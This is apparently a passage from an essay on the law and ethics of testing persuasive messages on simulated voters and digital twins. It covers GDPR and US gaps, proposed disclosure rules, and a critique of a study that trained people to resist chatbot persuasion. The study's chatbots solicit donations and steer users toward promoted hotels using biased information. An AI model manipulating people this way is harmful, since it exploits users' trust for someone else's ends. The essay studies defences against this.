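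This is why digital twins are the most legally difficult kind of simulated voter, as Karpas reports. Novelli prefers a synthetic population that copies no real individual, which mostly avoids the GDPR. But a manipulator can mostly avoid the GDPR the same way, and personas are good enough to predict average effects. The GDPR, the strongest of the three laws, therefore protects people from being modelled without permission but does much less to protect them from the messages a model helps choose. It is also hard to enforce against someone who keeps a twin secret.

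### The position in the United States

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law and no federal equivalent of the EU's rules on targeting political adverts. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, so it could pursue a company that uses messages tested on digital twins to sell a quack cure. It has little authority over political messages, and the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

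State laws fill some of the gap. Around twenty states have general privacy laws, many of which let people opt out of targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. But California's applies only to for-profit businesses, which leaves out a candidate's own campaign. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and many states regulate deepfakes in elections. None of these laws was designed for text that looks truthful and scored well with a simulated audience. An American campaign is therefore unlikely to break any law by privately testing its drafts on personas, and its vendor's terms of use may be the strictest rules it faces.

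### Disclosing synthetic respondents

Disclosure rules are easier to agree on, since they don't stop anyone from testing. The code of conduct that the market-research association ESOMAR shares with the International Chamber of Commerce, revised in 2025, asks researchers to be open about their use of AI and synthetic data. A short standard for simulated audiences could turn that principle into five facts that anyone publishing results must give:

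- how many real people answered, separately from the number of simulated ones
- whether the simulated respondents were twins or personas, and what data they came from
- which model answered, on what date and with what instructions
- how accurate the predictions were on held-out answers from real people, next to a simple baseline
- whether the study predicted ratings, attitudes or behaviour

The first item would prevent the most obvious abuse. A press release that reports "a survey of 5,000 smokers" sounds authoritative, but readers would judge it differently if they knew the survey covered 5,000 twins checked against 100 people. The fourth would have shown that a constant guess could match several impressive results. Clients need the same facts as the public, because a campaign that pays for 5,000 interviews should know if it is buying answers from a chatbot.

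Pollsters have their reputations to protect, so most would probably comply if newspapers refused to print results without these details. But the standard does nothing to stop a manipulator who keeps the results private.

### Preparing the audience

Labelling messages as AI-written may not protect their readers. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, cite earlier experiments in which such labels barely changed how persuasive the messages were. They tried training people instead. In their tutorial, LLMimic, a person spends about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model. The player predicts the next word, imitates example answers and learns to choose the replies that people reward. The tutorial also shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

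Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a particular cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some of them as "featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or picked a promoted hotel. The participants knew that no real money was involved.

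The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Odds are the number of people a chatbot persuaded divided by the number it didn't, so the drop in percentage points is smaller than 42. In the comparison group, 32.4% of those asked for money without a cause agreed to pay, and cutting those odds by 42% would lower the share to about 22%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true reduction in odds could be from 1% to 66%. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the tutorial, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

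It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who resisted. Perhaps just thinking about persuasion for 15 minutes made people more wary, in which case a short warning might work as well.

The greater worry is that the tutorial may also weaken honest persuasion. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial builds a general resistance to honest persuasion as well as manipulation. If it made smokers equally resistant to a truthful message about quitting, a health agency that promoted the tutorial would undermine its own campaign.

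Fan and colleagues see some signs that people became more discerning. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial promised more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and for the chatbot without a cause they are probably based on about fifteen people in one group and fewer in the other. Participants who took the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues find encouraging. But that chatbot was steering people towards particular hotels, and biased information was the tactic they found most often in its messages, so trusting it more does not suggest better discernment.

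A better test would randomly show people either a true or a false message on the same subject and check whether the tutorial reduces belief in the false message more than in the true one. Comparing the two effects would require far more than 274 people. The test should also include messages written by people, because a leaflet that a person wrote and then tested on digital twins has no signs of AI writing for readers to recognise.
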